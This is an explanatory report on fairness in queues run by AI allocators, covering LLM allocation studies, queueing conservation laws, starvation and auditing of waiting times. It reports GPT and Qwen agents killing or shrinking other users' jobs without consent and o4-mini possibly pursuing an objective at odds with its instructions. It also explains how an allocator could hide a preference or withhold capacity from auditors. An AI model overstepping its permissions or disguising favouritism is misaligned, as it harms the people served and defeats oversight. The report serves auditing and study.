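But the studies' findings can also conflict sharply. Arctotherium (2025), an independent analyst published in the opinionated outlet Pirate Wires, put thousands of moral dilemmas to language models and found only Grok truly egalitarian. White Circle ranks Grok 4.1 as the most biased of its 15 models. The two tests used different questions and may have used different versions of Grok, so both results could be right. If so, a hospital would learn little from either about how a model would behave with the hospital's own prompts and patients.

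### Sharing out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models were each tested as an allocator, assigning tasks one at a time over many rounds to 12 recipients. The recipients were smaller language models standing in for people. Each task represented a chance to work, so recipients with more tasks counted as better off. The recipients differed in ability, and the allocator could see how each had performed.

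The table shows some of the results, along with those of simple rules that used no language model. Evenness is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 if everyone gets the same number of tasks. Efficiency measures correct answers relative to their cost.

| Allocator | Evenness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
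| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule: whoever has been most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models tend to sacrifice equality for efficiency. The models look worse when compared with simple allocation rules. Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient of the 20 models, achieved little more than half the efficiency of a rule that follows past results. GPT-5-High shared the work far less evenly than chance, with only a modest gain in efficiency.

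The study offers another explanation for part of this. Each recipient started with a public rating, and the models that rank highest as chatbots tended to give that rating more weight than the recipient's actual performance. An observer who saw only the unequal shares might conclude that the allocator was pursuing efficiency, when it was partly following the ratings.

Small changes to the instructions changed how models divided resources. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning cut the evenness of its allocations from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with a penalty for inequality raised evenness by 0.08 on average but reduced efficiency. An operator who shortens a model's answers to save money could therefore unintentionally change who gets served.

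### Waits on a simulated computing cluster

Most of these studies count choices. Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, also measured waiting times. They had two models from 2025, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, schedule jobs on a simulated cluster of 256 computers. They prompted the models to balance several goals, including short total running time, high use of the machines and similar waits for all users, and to avoid leaving anyone waiting indefinitely. The models gave a written reason for every action.

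This often worked well. When a few very long jobs dominated the workload, average waits were far shorter under both models than under first come, first served. But with a light workload of small jobs, o4-mini was notably unfair. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that it favoured "easy wins" such as smaller jobs and left others waiting. If so, it was pursuing an objective that conflicted with its instructions.

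The fairness measure gives some reason for doubt. Jain's index is the square of the sum of users' waits, divided by the number of users times the sum of the squared waits. It equals 1 when everyone waits equally long. If one of four users waits and the other three do not, it equals 0.25, whether the wait lasts two seconds or two hours. Jobs in this workload competed little for machines, so the poor score might reflect very short waits. On 100 real jobs from the Polaris supercomputer, o4-mini was particularly fair between users, so the apparent unfairness was not consistent across workloads.

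Comparing users also does not amount to a waiting-time audit, because it doesn't hold priority or job size constant. Someone who submits large jobs may wait longer than someone who submits small ones even if the system favours neither.

Even less is known about hospitals. Stays became shorter overall with the triage tool that Taylor and colleagues studied, but one class of patients could still have waited longer. Ashour and colleagues describe the equity findings in their review as assumption-dependent projections rather than observed outcomes.

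### Agents that share a resource

Sometimes each user has an agent, and who gets served depends on what the agents do to one another, not on an order set by a single allocator. People can then miss deadlines even if no agent favours anyone.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes experiments with 16 agents, each trying to get one job done on either of two simulated servers. The larger server had been down but could now handle six jobs per round, while the smaller one could handle two. In one experiment, nine jobs remained for the last round, and the agents had just seen evidence that the larger server was working again. In all 24 runs where the instructions explained how the server could recover, the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose the larger server. Six jobs finished and three missed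 the deadline, while the smaller server sat idle. Using both servers could have finished eight.

A lottery decided which six got through, so the losses didn't fall on any particular class. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. With two of them, giving the agents different numbers, without instructions for using them, spread the requests out and got more jobs done.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found differences between models that look more like preferences. They tested five models in 77 simulated scenarios, comparing a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet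 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara et al. did not check its judgements against people's.

Runs with this kind of interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who tracked only total output might therefore prefer the models that killed other people's jobs. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly between users than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models, so the choice of model affected who lost out.

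Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could be seen on time only if an agent moved someone's routine appointment. Agents often avoided doing that, which favoured patients who already had appointments over patients who needed them more. When all the facts about a patient came in one call, Opus 5's agents booked a later day for 75% of the urgent patients who missed their deadline. Sonnet 5's agents offered 53% of the urgent patients who missed theirs an alternative, such as a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

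Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents not to redirect urgent patients to any alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. With Opus 5, the urgent patient was seen on time and the displaced patient got a new appointment in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5%. With Sonnet 5, the share rose from 65.3% to 91.8%. The single coordinators, without these instructions, had achieved 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively. The agents' reluctance to move routine appointments mostly disappeared once the rules covered the case, so it seems to have been a default they followed in the absence of instructions.

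## Priority rules and the law that fixes total waiting

A preference for one class over another affects people in a queue by lengthening or shortening their waits. Mathematicians worked out the size of these changes for simple queues decades ago. They also proved a conservation law, which limits what an allocator can achieve by changing the order of service.

### One clinician and two classes

In a hypothetical walk-in clinic with one clinician, 5.4 patients arrive per hour on average and consultations average 10 minutes. The clinician is therefore busy for 54 minutes per hour on average, which is a load of 0.9. Half the patients belong to class A and half to class B, and both classes have the same mix of need levels.

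Patients arrive at random, so an arrival is equally likely at any moment, whatever happened before. Consultation lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short consultations and a few very long ones. Under this distribution, a consultation will last another 10 minutes on average, however long it has already lasted. These assumptions do not quite match real clinics, but they keep the arithmetic short, and the main result holds without them.

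If the clinician sees patients in order of arrival, patients in both classes wait 90 minutes on average (0.9/0.1 × 10 minutes). By Little's law, 8.1 people are waiting on average.

Now suppose the clinician always takes A patients before B patients, sees patients within each class in order of arrival, and never interrupts a consultation. This rule is called non-preemptive priority. Cobham (1954) derived the mean waits for such a queue in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, using messages on a crowded communication channel as the example.

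Start with a class A patient who has just walked in. Nine times in ten the clinician is busy, with an average of 10 minutes to go, so the patient waits an average of 0.9 × 10, or 9, minutes for the current consultation to end. Call this W₀. The patient also waits for the A patients already in line. By Little's law there are λ₁W₁ of them on average, writing 1 for class A and 2 for class B. Each takes 10 minutes, so together they take ρ₁W₁ minutes, where ρ₁ is class A's part of the load, here 0.45. Therefore

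W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = W₀/(1 − ρ₁)

A class B patient waits for the current consultation, for the A patients in line and for the B patients in line. On top of that, every A patient who arrives during the wait goes ahead too, which adds ρ₁W₂ minutes:

W₂ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂

The first two terms on the right add up to W₁, so

W₂ = W₁/(1 − ρ) = W₀/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

In the clinic, class A waits 9/0.55 minutes, or about 16, and class B waits about 164. With two classes, the lower-priority class always waits 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as the higher-priority class, which is ten times as long at this load and more at a higher load.

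*The M/G/1 priority system*, a set of lecture notes, applies the same steps to any number of classes and any distribution of service times. The mean wait of class k is W₀ divided by the product of two factors: 1 minus the combined load of the classes above k, and 1 minus the combined load of those classes and k itself. All of this requires a total load below 1. Cobham first claimed that the formula also worked for a permanently overloaded system, but withdrew the claim in *Priority Assignment* (1955).

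### The conservation law

Compared with first come, first served, class A's mean wait fell by 74 minutes and class B's rose by 74. The two figures match because the classes are the same size and need equally long consultations. The general rule comes from Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. Multiply each class's mean wait by its load, and the sum is the same for every order of service in a large family:

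ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + … = constant

Under first come, first served, the clinic's sum is 0.45 × 90 + 0.45 × 90, or 81. Under strict priority for A, it is 0.45 × 16.4 + 0.45 × 163.6, which is also 81.

The 81 is the average number of minutes of work in the waiting room, since 8.1 people are waiting on average and each needs 10 minutes. Ayesta (2007), in *A Unifying Conservation Law for Single-Server Queues*, starts from the unfinished work in a queue. This work increases at each arrival by the length of the new job, and it falls by one minute per minute while the server is busy. Neither change depends on which job the server has picked.

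The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the proof for one server trivial and gave it in a few lines in *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (1982). The total is the sum of each patient's wait multiplied by that patient's own service time. Suppose patient p goes in just before patient q, who is already waiting. If they swap places, p waits longer by q's service time and q waits less by p's. So p's product rises by the two service times multiplied together, and q's falls by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged.

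For example, suppose p needs 5 minutes, q needs 20, and both arrive when the clinician is free. If p goes first, q waits 5 minutes and the sum is 5 × 20 = 100. If q goes first, p waits 20 minutes and the sum is 20 × 5 = 100. The order doesn't affect anyone behind them, because the pair takes 25 minutes either way.

Swaps like this can turn any order into any other without changing the sum. The person who should go first moves forward one place at a time, then the person who should go second, and so on.

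Kleinrock's version, which uses class averages, follows if the allocator ignores how long each individual's service will take. The average product of wait and service time for a class is then its mean wait multiplied by its mean service time.

Dijkstra lists three assumptions: no server is idle while a customer waits, the order does not affect anyone's arrival or service time, and nobody's service is interrupted. Patients who get sicker in the waiting room and then need longer treatment would break the second assumption. Arrivals need not be random. Kleinrock assumed that they were, but *An Alternative Proof of a Conservation Law for the Queue G/G/1* proved the law under wider conditions. *On the Conservation Law and the Performance Space of Single Server Systems* extends the law to rules that change with time or adapt to what has happened, so it also applies to a model that keeps learning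 while in use.

### The waits an allocator can choose from

The law limits which pairs of mean waits an allocator can give classes A and B. Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018) explain in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* that, with class A's mean wait plotted on one axis and class B's on the other, every achievable pair lies on a straight line segment. The ends of the segment are the waits under strict priority for A and strict priority for B. No rule can get class A's mean wait below 16 minutes in this clinic, because A patients still have to wait for each other and for whoever is already with the clinician.

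Every point between the ends is reachable, and there are several ways to get there. One is a lottery each time the clinician becomes free, with more tickets for each patient of one class. Another is a clock that runs faster for one class, so that an A patient who has waited 30 minutes ranks level with a B patient who has waited an hour. Gupta and colleagues give formulas for both, which produce these mean waits in the clinic:

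| Rule | Class A (minutes) | Class B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 16 | 164 |
| Lottery, three tickets per A patient and one per B | 53 | 127 |
| Clock runs twice as fast for A | 64 | 116 |
| Lottery, two tickets per A patient and one per B | 65 | 115 |
| First come, first served | 90 | 90 |
| B always first | 164 | 16 |

The weighted sum is 81 in every row. With three classes, the segment becomes a polygon with up to six corners, one for each strict ranking of the classes.

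The lottery is a good model of a mild hidden preference. B patients often win the draw, so no single call looks like a breach, but with three tickets to one against them they wait more than twice as long. Two quite different mechanisms in the table also produce mean waits within about a minute and a half of each other. An auditor can therefore use mean waits to judge how far the allocator has moved along the segment, but they are a poor guide to which mechanism moved it.

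### Who pays for a favour

The law implies that if class A waits less than it would under first come, first served, some other class must wait more. Favouring class A therefore leaves a trace in the waiting times that an auditor can look for, even if every decision has a good excuse.

A priority rule can be very hard to detect from the waits of the patients it disadvantages. Suppose class A is only 1% of the clinic's patients and always goes first. Its mean wait falls from 90 minutes to about 9, while everyone else's rises by about 50 seconds. Complaints from the other 99% would never reveal this. An auditor could easily find it by comparing the two classes, but would first have to think of separating that 1% from the rest.

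Unequal service times make the ordinary average misleading. Change the clinic so that A patients need 5 minutes on average and B patients 20, and let four times as many A patients arrive, so that each class still accounts for a load of 0.45. W₀ is now 11.25 minutes, and the formulas give:

| Rule | Class A (minutes) | Class B (minutes) | Average patient (minutes) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
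| A always first | 20 | 205 | 57 | 101 |
| First come, first served | 113 | 113 | 113 | 101 |
| B always first | 205 | 20 | 168 | 101 |

A manager who puts A first could truthfully report that the average wait had halved, even though the clinician has done no extra work and the B patients' wait has nearly doubled. Conversely, someone who sees the average rise from 113 minutes to 168 could wrongly conclude that the clinician has been working less. Only the load-weighted sum distinguishes a change in the order of patients from a change in the amount of work.

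Even that sum can change if the allocator knows how long each job will take. *The M/G/1 priority system* calculates the waits when the shortest job always goes next. At a load of 0.9, the mean wait falls from 9 service times to 3.20, which would be a drop from 90 minutes to 32 in the original clinic. The class version of the law no longer applies, and the sum falls from 81 to about 29.

Dijkstra's version still holds, because it weights each wait by that patient's own service time, and the total is 81 as before. The long jobs pay. A patient who needs 40 minutes waits four and a half hours on average, and one who needs 100 minutes waits almost fifteen. El-Taha (2017), in *A general workload conservation law with applications to queueing systems*, relates the mean delay to the covariance between service times and waits, a measure of how far long jobs are also the ones that wait longest. For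 one server that never idles, this can be written as

ρW + λ × covariance = constant

where W is the mean wait of all patients. The more the waiting falls on long jobs, the lower the ordinary average. An auditor who has individual service times should therefore use them as the weights. Otherwise a scheduler that merely favours short jobs would seem to have made waiting disappear.

### Waiting that no reordering can explain

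The law can also be used to detect withheld capacity. Suppose the clinic openly sells class A a fast lane. Strict priority would explain mean waits of 16 minutes for A and 164 for B. But if B waits 200 minutes while A still waits 16, the weighted sum is 97 instead of 81. B's extra 36 minutes didn't shorten A's wait, so the clinician must have been idle, or slow, while people waited.

A business can have a reason to make some customers wait longer than necessary. Afèche (2013), in *Incentive-Compatible Revenue Management in Queueing Systems*, studied a firm that sells faster and slower service to customers whose patience it cannot observe. The cμ rule minimises the cost of delay but doesn't always maximise revenue. Sometimes the firm earns more by serving impatient customers first and artificially lengthening the patient customers' wait, because impatient customers will pay more to avoid the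 slow option if it is bad enough. The firm might truthfully declare its rule as "premium customers first" without disclosing that it also wastes capacity to delay everyone else.

Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026), in *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, include this possibility in a mathematical model of a queue for AI agents' services. Their scheduler may idle or deliberately delay a class, and the conservation law then becomes an inequality: the weighted sum can be higher than the work-conserving value but never lower. (They count total time in the system instead of waiting time, since their server can interrupt a job.)

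A textbook constant like 81 is a long-run average for random arrivals, so an auditor should not compare it with a single week's records. A week in which patients came in bunches could produce a much higher figure even if the clinician was never idle while someone waited. Dijkstra's version avoids this problem because, for one server and any period that starts and ends with an empty clinic, the sum depends only on when people arrived and how long each service took. The auditor can calculate the sum that first come, first served would have produced with the same arrivals and service times, and compare it with the recorded sum. The two should match exactly, whatever order the clinician used. A higher recorded sum means that the clinician was idle while someone waited.

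Such idleness can be accidental. Bugs in the Linux operating system's scheduler have left processor cores idle for seconds at a time while programs were waiting to run. The check establishes that capacity went unused while people waited, which the operator then has to explain.

Slow work is harder to detect because it is recorded as service. If the clinician takes 10.5 minutes per consultation instead of 10, the load rises to 0.945 and the mean wait under first come, first served doubles from 90 minutes to 180. The recorded service times account for the whole increase, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. To detect the extra half-minute, the auditor needs an independent standard for how long a consultation should take.

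People do slow down in this way. In *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, Chan (2016) found that emergency doctors kept patients longer when they expected more work to come, a practice Chan calls "foot-dragging". Stanford FSI's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians* reports that letting doctors divide the patients among themselves, instead of having a nurse assign them, cut lengths of stay by 11% to 15%. This evidence is about doctors, not software, but it illustrates how an undeclared goal, here avoiding the next patient, can affect a queue without changing anyone's place in it.

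An AI service can openly set the length of a job by deciding how much reasoning to spend on each request. In the model by Elmachtoub and colleagues, more reasoning gives a better answer but keeps everyone else waiting longer. Once the scheduler has chosen the lengths, the cμ rule determines the order. If there are enough patient customers, the best plan for all customers together can give the patient ones shorter service and put them ahead of the impatient ones.

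Declaring the cμ rule is a weaker safeguard when the allocator controls the length of jobs as well as their order. It could shorten the jobs of whichever class it wanted to put first, then correctly point out that the rule puts short jobs first, so an auditor would have to ask why those jobs were short.

Delay can also come after the work is finished. *Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control for Service Systems* models a firm that serves everyone in order of arrival but sometimes holds back a patient customer's completed job, so that it can charge impatient customers more for prompt release. In the basic model, this raised revenue by 11% on average and by up to 49%. An online photo editor could hold back finished pictures in the same way. The weighted sum would look normal, because it includes only the wait before service. To reveal the delay, the record would also need to show when each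 customer received the result.

### Several servers, and people who leave

With more than one server, the law can fail even if no server idles while a customer is waiting. Dijkstra's counterexample has two servers and three customers who arrive together, needing 1, 1 and 2 minutes of service. If the 2-minute customer and one 1-minute customer go first, the other 1-minute customer waits 1 minute. Multiplying each customer's wait by their service time and adding the results gives 1. If both 1-minute customers go first, the 2-minute customer waits 1 minute and the sum is 2.

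The sum has doubled because the servers no longer finish together, even though no server was ever idle while someone waited. With the long job first, both servers work for 2 minutes. With the short jobs first, one server runs out of work after 1 minute, and the other works alone until the end of minute 3. Dijkstra shows that the sum is the same for all orders that keep the same number of servers busy at each moment. *Age-Optimal Multi-Flow Status Updating with Errors* (2023) makes the same point about data networks, where some servers are often idle while others are still busy.

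So a high sum in a ward with several doctors may mean only that the long cases went last. There are still two reasons to use the check. Federgruen and Groenevelt (1988), in *M/G/c Queueing Systems with Multiple Customer Classes*, show that the law holds for long-run averages with any number of identical servers if all classes have the same distribution of service times and the allocator knows only a customer's class, not how long that customer will take. For example, suppose the original clinic has a second clinician and twice as many patients. First come, first served then gives both classes a mean wait of 43 minutes, while strict priority gives A about 8 minutes and B about 78, which also average 43.

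The other reason is that the error has a limit. *Optimal Multiserver Scheduling with Unknown Job Sizes in Heavy Traffic* (2020) compares a queue with k servers to one with a single fast server, for a broad family of rules. The work that can delay a given job differs between the two by at most an amount proportional to k − 1, which does not grow as the queue gets longer. The law should therefore be roughly right in a small, very busy department, and a very large excess there would still need explaining. The law is much less useful with dozens of servers and a moderate load, where an auditor would do better to simulate the declared rule on the recorded arrivals.

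People who leave without being served cause the opposite error, because the queue no longer has to handle their work. *Queuing with Heterogeneous Users* (2017) points out that the order of service can affect how many customers are lost, and so how much work the queue receives. If long waits drive some class B patients home, the weighted sum for those who stay can fall below 81, and the clinic can then withhold some capacity without the sum looking too high.

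## Starvation and the effect of load

The harm a preference does depends heavily on how busy the queue is. A rule that delays one class of patients by a few minutes in a quiet clinic can leave the same class waiting indefinitely in a crowded one.

### Starvation, long waits and refusals

Starvation means that a class waits without bound, or far beyond any declared limit, because the allocator keeps serving others first. It differs from a long wait in a slow queue, where someone may wait five hours because thirty people arrived earlier, but moves closer to the front as each of them is served. A starved patient can wait all day without getting any closer, because new arrivals keep going ahead.

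Starvation also differs from refusal in that it gives patients no decision to appeal. They still have a place in line, whereas patients whom a clinic turns away know they have been refused and can go elsewhere or perhaps appeal. An allocator whose objective is to keep a class out can therefore do so without refusing anyone.

### The same rule at different loads

The clinic in the last section had one clinician, 10-minute consultations on average, and two equally large classes, with class A always going first. Changing only the number of arrivals gives these mean waits from Cobham's formulas:

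| Load | Patients per hour | Class A (minutes) | Class B (minutes) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 7 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 16 | 164 | 147 minutes |
| 0.98 | 5.88 | 19 | 961 | nearly 16 hours |

Going from a load of 0.9 to 0.98 takes only about one more patient every two hours. Class A hardly notices, while class B's mean wait rises from under three hours to sixteen. (A clinic that closes every evening would never get there, because an average like this takes weeks of continuous operation to build up. Queues for visas, surgery or computing time don't close.)

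Once the load passes 1, class B's wait has no long-run average because it keeps growing. Suppose 7.2 patients arrive per hour, half from each class, which is a load of 1.2. Class A patients need 36 minutes of the clinician's time per hour, and their average wait stays at 25 minutes. That leaves 24 minutes per hour for class B, enough to treat 2.4 of the 3.6 patients who arrive. The class B line therefore grows by 1.2 patients per hour, which adds half an hour to the wait for a new class B arrival every hour, so that someone arriving after ten hours waits five hours.

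Waits would also grow without limit under first come, first served, as they do whenever work arrives at least as fast as a team can do it (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026, *Queue & AI*). But everyone's wait would grow by the same 12 minutes per hour. Strict priority puts the entire overload on class B, so a manager who watches only class A's waits would not know that the clinic was overloaded.

Human checks may also weaken as load rises. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team that reviews drafts produced by AI. Time spent on one draft delays everything else in the queue. As the queue lengthens, a reviewer who wants to minimise total loss therefore examines only the riskier drafts and spends less time on each. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing real reviewers. If it holds for people who supervise an AI allocator, they will check its choices least when the queue is longest,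 which is also when a given preference does the most harm.

### A preference that acts one time in ten

An allocator can produce a noticeable gap without favouring class A consistently. A busy period runs from the moment someone walks into an empty clinic until the clinic is next empty. Suppose the allocator rolls a ten-sided die at the start of each busy period. If it shows a 1, A patients go first until the clinic empties. Otherwise, everyone goes in order of arrival.

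At a load of 0.9, A patients then wait 82.6 minutes on average and B patients 97.4. The gap is about 15 minutes, a tenth of the gap under permanent priority. Yet fewer than one call in ten departs from the order of arrival.

The gap is exactly a tenth because the order of service does not affect when a busy period ends or who arrives during it. Favoured periods therefore contain a tenth of all A patients in the long run. Those patients wait 16.4 minutes on average and the other nine-tenths wait 90, so the overall mean is 0.1 × 16.4 + 0.9 × 90. The same reasoning applies to class B and to any other proportion of favoured periods. It would not hold exactly if the allocator changed rules partway through a busy period, because the patients waiting at that point would depend on the old rule.

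The same die produces a gap of 40 seconds at a load of 0.5 and 94 minutes at a load of 0.98, so an auditor who tested the clinic in a quiet month could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to find.

Favouring class A in randomly chosen busy periods also has no effect in many of them. At a load of 0.9, more than half of all busy periods consist of a single patient, who doesn't wait. An allocator that favoured class A only when the waiting room was already full could produce a larger gap with the same number of irregular calls.

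### Priority that grows with waiting

The standard remedy for starvation is to raise people's priority as they wait, which computer scientists call aging. Kleinrock and Finkelstein (1967), in *Time Dependent Priority Queues*, analyse a family of such rules. A person from group p who has waited for a time t has priority

q = bₚ × tʳ

and the server always takes the person with the highest q. Each group has its own b, and r sets how sharply priority climbs. With r = 1, this is the clock from the last section that runs faster for one class.

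The rule approaches strict priority as r approaches 0, and first come, first served as r grows. Kleinrock and Finkelstein prove that any rule using the same r for every group serves people in exactly the same order as a rule with r = 1 and suitably adjusted growth rates. Two hospitals could therefore publish quite different formulas and still serve patients in the same order. For example, if r = 2 and one group's b is four times the other's, the order is the same as with r = 1 and the first group's priority growing twice as fast as the other's.

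Aging protects people with low priority at the expense of those with high priority, who in a hospital are the urgent cases. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's patients are urgent and the rest are routine, with a load of 0.9 and equally long consultations. Kleinrock and Finkelstein's formulas give these mean waits:

| Rule | Urgent (minutes) | Routine (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent always first | 10 | 99 |
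| Clock runs ten times as fast for urgent | 19 | 98 |
| Clock runs twice as fast for urgent | 52 | 94 |
| First come, first served | 90 | 90 |

With the tenfold clock, urgent patients wait nearly twice as long, while routine patients save one minute on average. The saving is small because there are nine routine patients for every urgent one, so each urgent patient's extra waiting time is divided among nine people.

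Routine patients gain a limit on overtaking. Under the tenfold clock, a routine patient who has waited 100 minutes goes ahead of any urgent patient who has waited less than ten. But if the clinic becomes permanently overloaded, urgent patients' waits also grow without limit, at about a tenth of the rate for routine patients. Under strict priority, urgent patients' waits would have stayed short.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the load and on how harm grows with waiting. Kleinrock and Finkelstein calculate the best clocks for two groups when harm rises faster than a group's mean wait. Suppose harm rises with the square of the mean wait and is twice as high for an urgent patient as for a routine one. Strict priority is then best up to a load of 0.5. At a load of 0.9, the best clock runs only 2.25 times as fast for urgent patients as for routine ones, and it does better than both strict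 priority and first come, first served. An operator that tunes its rule on quiet days may therefore choose one that is too harsh on routine patients on busy days.

### Whether shortest job first starves long jobs

Shortest job first is a common example of a rule that starves people. The argument against it is based on long waits like the one in the last section, where a patient who needs 40 minutes waits four and a half hours at a load of 0.9. At a load of ρ, the longest job waits 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as it would in order of arrival, or ten times as long at 0.9 and fifty times at 0.98. Above a load of 1, the longest jobs may never get served.

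The defence of putting short jobs first is that very few people wait longer than they would in order of arrival. Below a load of 1, every wait has a finite average. In this clinic, only patients who need more than about 27 minutes wait longer, and they are 6% of the total. In general, at a load of 0.9, the jobs that wait longer are the longest ones, which together make up 24% of the work. In a computer system where a few enormous jobs account for much of the work, that could be well under 1% of jobs.

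A defender of shortest job first can also argue that a wait should be judged relative to the length of the consultation. Under first come, first served, a patient who needs one minute waits 90 times that long, whereas under shortest job first the patient who needs 40 minutes waits about seven times that long, which seems less disproportionate.

Both sides are right about the arithmetic, so the answer depends on who has the long jobs. If anyone might need a long consultation on a bad day, everyone shares the longer waits over time, and most people are better off overall. But if long consultations mostly go to patients who need an interpreter, the same 6% are always at the back of the queue. The rule then has much the same effect as a preference against them, even though it is based only on minutes.

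### Waits by class on shared AI hardware

These calculations assume that the length of each job is known in advance. A scheduler for a language model has to estimate it, because the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it.

In *DriftSched*, Palaniappan (2026) compared five scheduling rules on one Nvidia L4 chip running a small language model. Each run had 3,000 requests from customers in the Premium, Standard and Batch tiers. The scheduler estimated the length of each request before placing it in the queue. The table shows mean waits over three runs in which the system estimated length roughly from word counts and corrected its estimates as it went along.

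| Rule | Premium (seconds) | Standard (seconds) | Batch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 238 | 239 | 243 |
| Weighted shares, 50/30/20 | 148 | 245 | 323 |
| Strict priority by tier | 67 | 243 | 417 |
| Priority with aging | 66 | 246 | 423 |
| Shortest job first | 218 | 149 | 87 |

Aging had no effect on the Batch tier, probably because priority rose too slowly to matter during the run. Palaniappan does not report the rate. An operator could truthfully say that its scheduler includes protection against starvation even if that protection had no effect.

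Shortest job first cut the average wait from 239 seconds to 150. Requests labelled short waited 3 seconds, and those labelled long waited 397, up from 258 when requests were served in order of arrival. The long requests were delayed substantially but not starved, and their waits couldn't have grown without limit because each run ended when the requests ran out. Palaniappan still lists starvation of long requests as a risk under sustained load.

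The rule also reversed the tiers, so the customers with the highest priority waited longest. Palaniappan attributes this to the rule's use of estimated size rather than tier, but the estimate includes a safety factor that depends on the customer's tier. Under strict priority, requests labelled long waited only 81 seconds on average, close to the Premium average of 67, which suggests that most of them came from Premium customers. Either those customers sent longer requests, or the safety factor made ordinary requests look long. If the safety factor was responsible, the rule would be sorting customers by tier even though it officially considers only length.

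The labels also make the measurements hard to compare. When the scheduler counted tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) instead of words, the wait for "long" requests under strict priority rose from 81 to 173 seconds. The rule had not changed, but the more accurate estimate had put different requests in the "long" group. Anyone comparing waits between groups therefore needs to know who set the group boundaries, and letting the allocator set them is risky.

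### What prediction errors do to everyone else

A wrong prediction also affects people whose own predictions were right. Suppose the clinic sees patients in order of arrival, and a triage model wrongly flags a new arrival as urgent and sends that patient to the front. Everyone already waiting then waits 10 minutes longer on average. At a load of 0.5, half a person is waiting on average, so the mistake adds 5 minutes of waiting in total. At 0.9, it adds 81 minutes, and at 0.98, eight hours. A model with a constant error rate therefore does far more damage in a crowded clinic.

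*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this problem using content moderation, where a classifier sorts posts and human reviewers work through them. The harm from a delay depends on the post's true type, but the scheduler has only the classifier's label. The paper's rule averages the harm over the types the post might be, weighting each by how often posts with that label turn out to be that type, whereas a naive scheduler treats the label as correct.

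In an invented example, each minute of delay does 10 units of harm for hate speech, 7 for misinformation and 1 for a harmless post, and all posts take equally long to review. Half the posts labelled hate speech are really harmless, as are 10% of those labelled misinformation, and the other labels are correct. The naive scheduler treats every label as correct and reviews the "hate speech" first. But the expected harm per minute of delay is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5, for a post labelled hate speech and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1, or 6.4, for one labelled misinformation, so the "misinformation" should go first. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their rule is the best possible as the load approaches 1. One assumption is that the harm from delay grows at an increasing rate.

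The naive scheduler has no hidden objective, since it would follow its declared costs perfectly if the labels were right. Its errors can still be concentrated in one class. If the classifier mistakes harmless posts for hate speech mainly in one dialect, harmless posts in that dialect are reviewed quickly and other posts wait longer. An auditor who saw only the waiting times might suspect that the difference was intentional.

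Lee and colleagues also trained schedulers on a simulated queue with ten classes, using deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. They tried 672 combinations of training settings, all with the same reward. The resulting costs varied widely, and all were higher than the cost of the simple rule. So an operator that publishes its scheduler's training reward has disclosed little about how the scheduler will treat people.

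### CARRP: applications held without refusal

The Controlled Application Review and Resolution Program (CARRP) is a 2008 US policy for immigration applications that raise a national security concern. Officials run it using databases and inquiries to other agencies, so it is evidence about government queues, not AI. It is a hard case because US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) held many flagged applications for years without refusing them, and most of the citizenship applicants eventually succeeded.

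The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how USCIS's Controlled Application Review and Resolution Program (CARRP) works. In a routine case, background checks lead to an interview and a decision. Under CARRP, officers first look for reasons the applicant is ineligible, then ask other agencies for information, which can take weeks to years. If the national security concern remains, an officer needs senior approval to grant the application. USCIS does not tell applicants that it has flagged them.

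One analysis before the court found that CARRP applications stayed pending two and a half times as long as others. By August 2020, the citizenship applicants covered by the lawsuit had waited 881 days on average, though the lawsuit covered only applications that took more than six months.

USCIS approved 81.69% of the citizenship applicants it put through CARRP between 2013 and 2019, and the court found no proof that it had wrongly denied anyone. This is good evidence that, for most applicants, the delay was not a disguised refusal. It is weaker evidence about those still waiting, because USCIS had classed the security concern as confirmed in 13% of pending citizenship cases, compared with 3% of decided ones.

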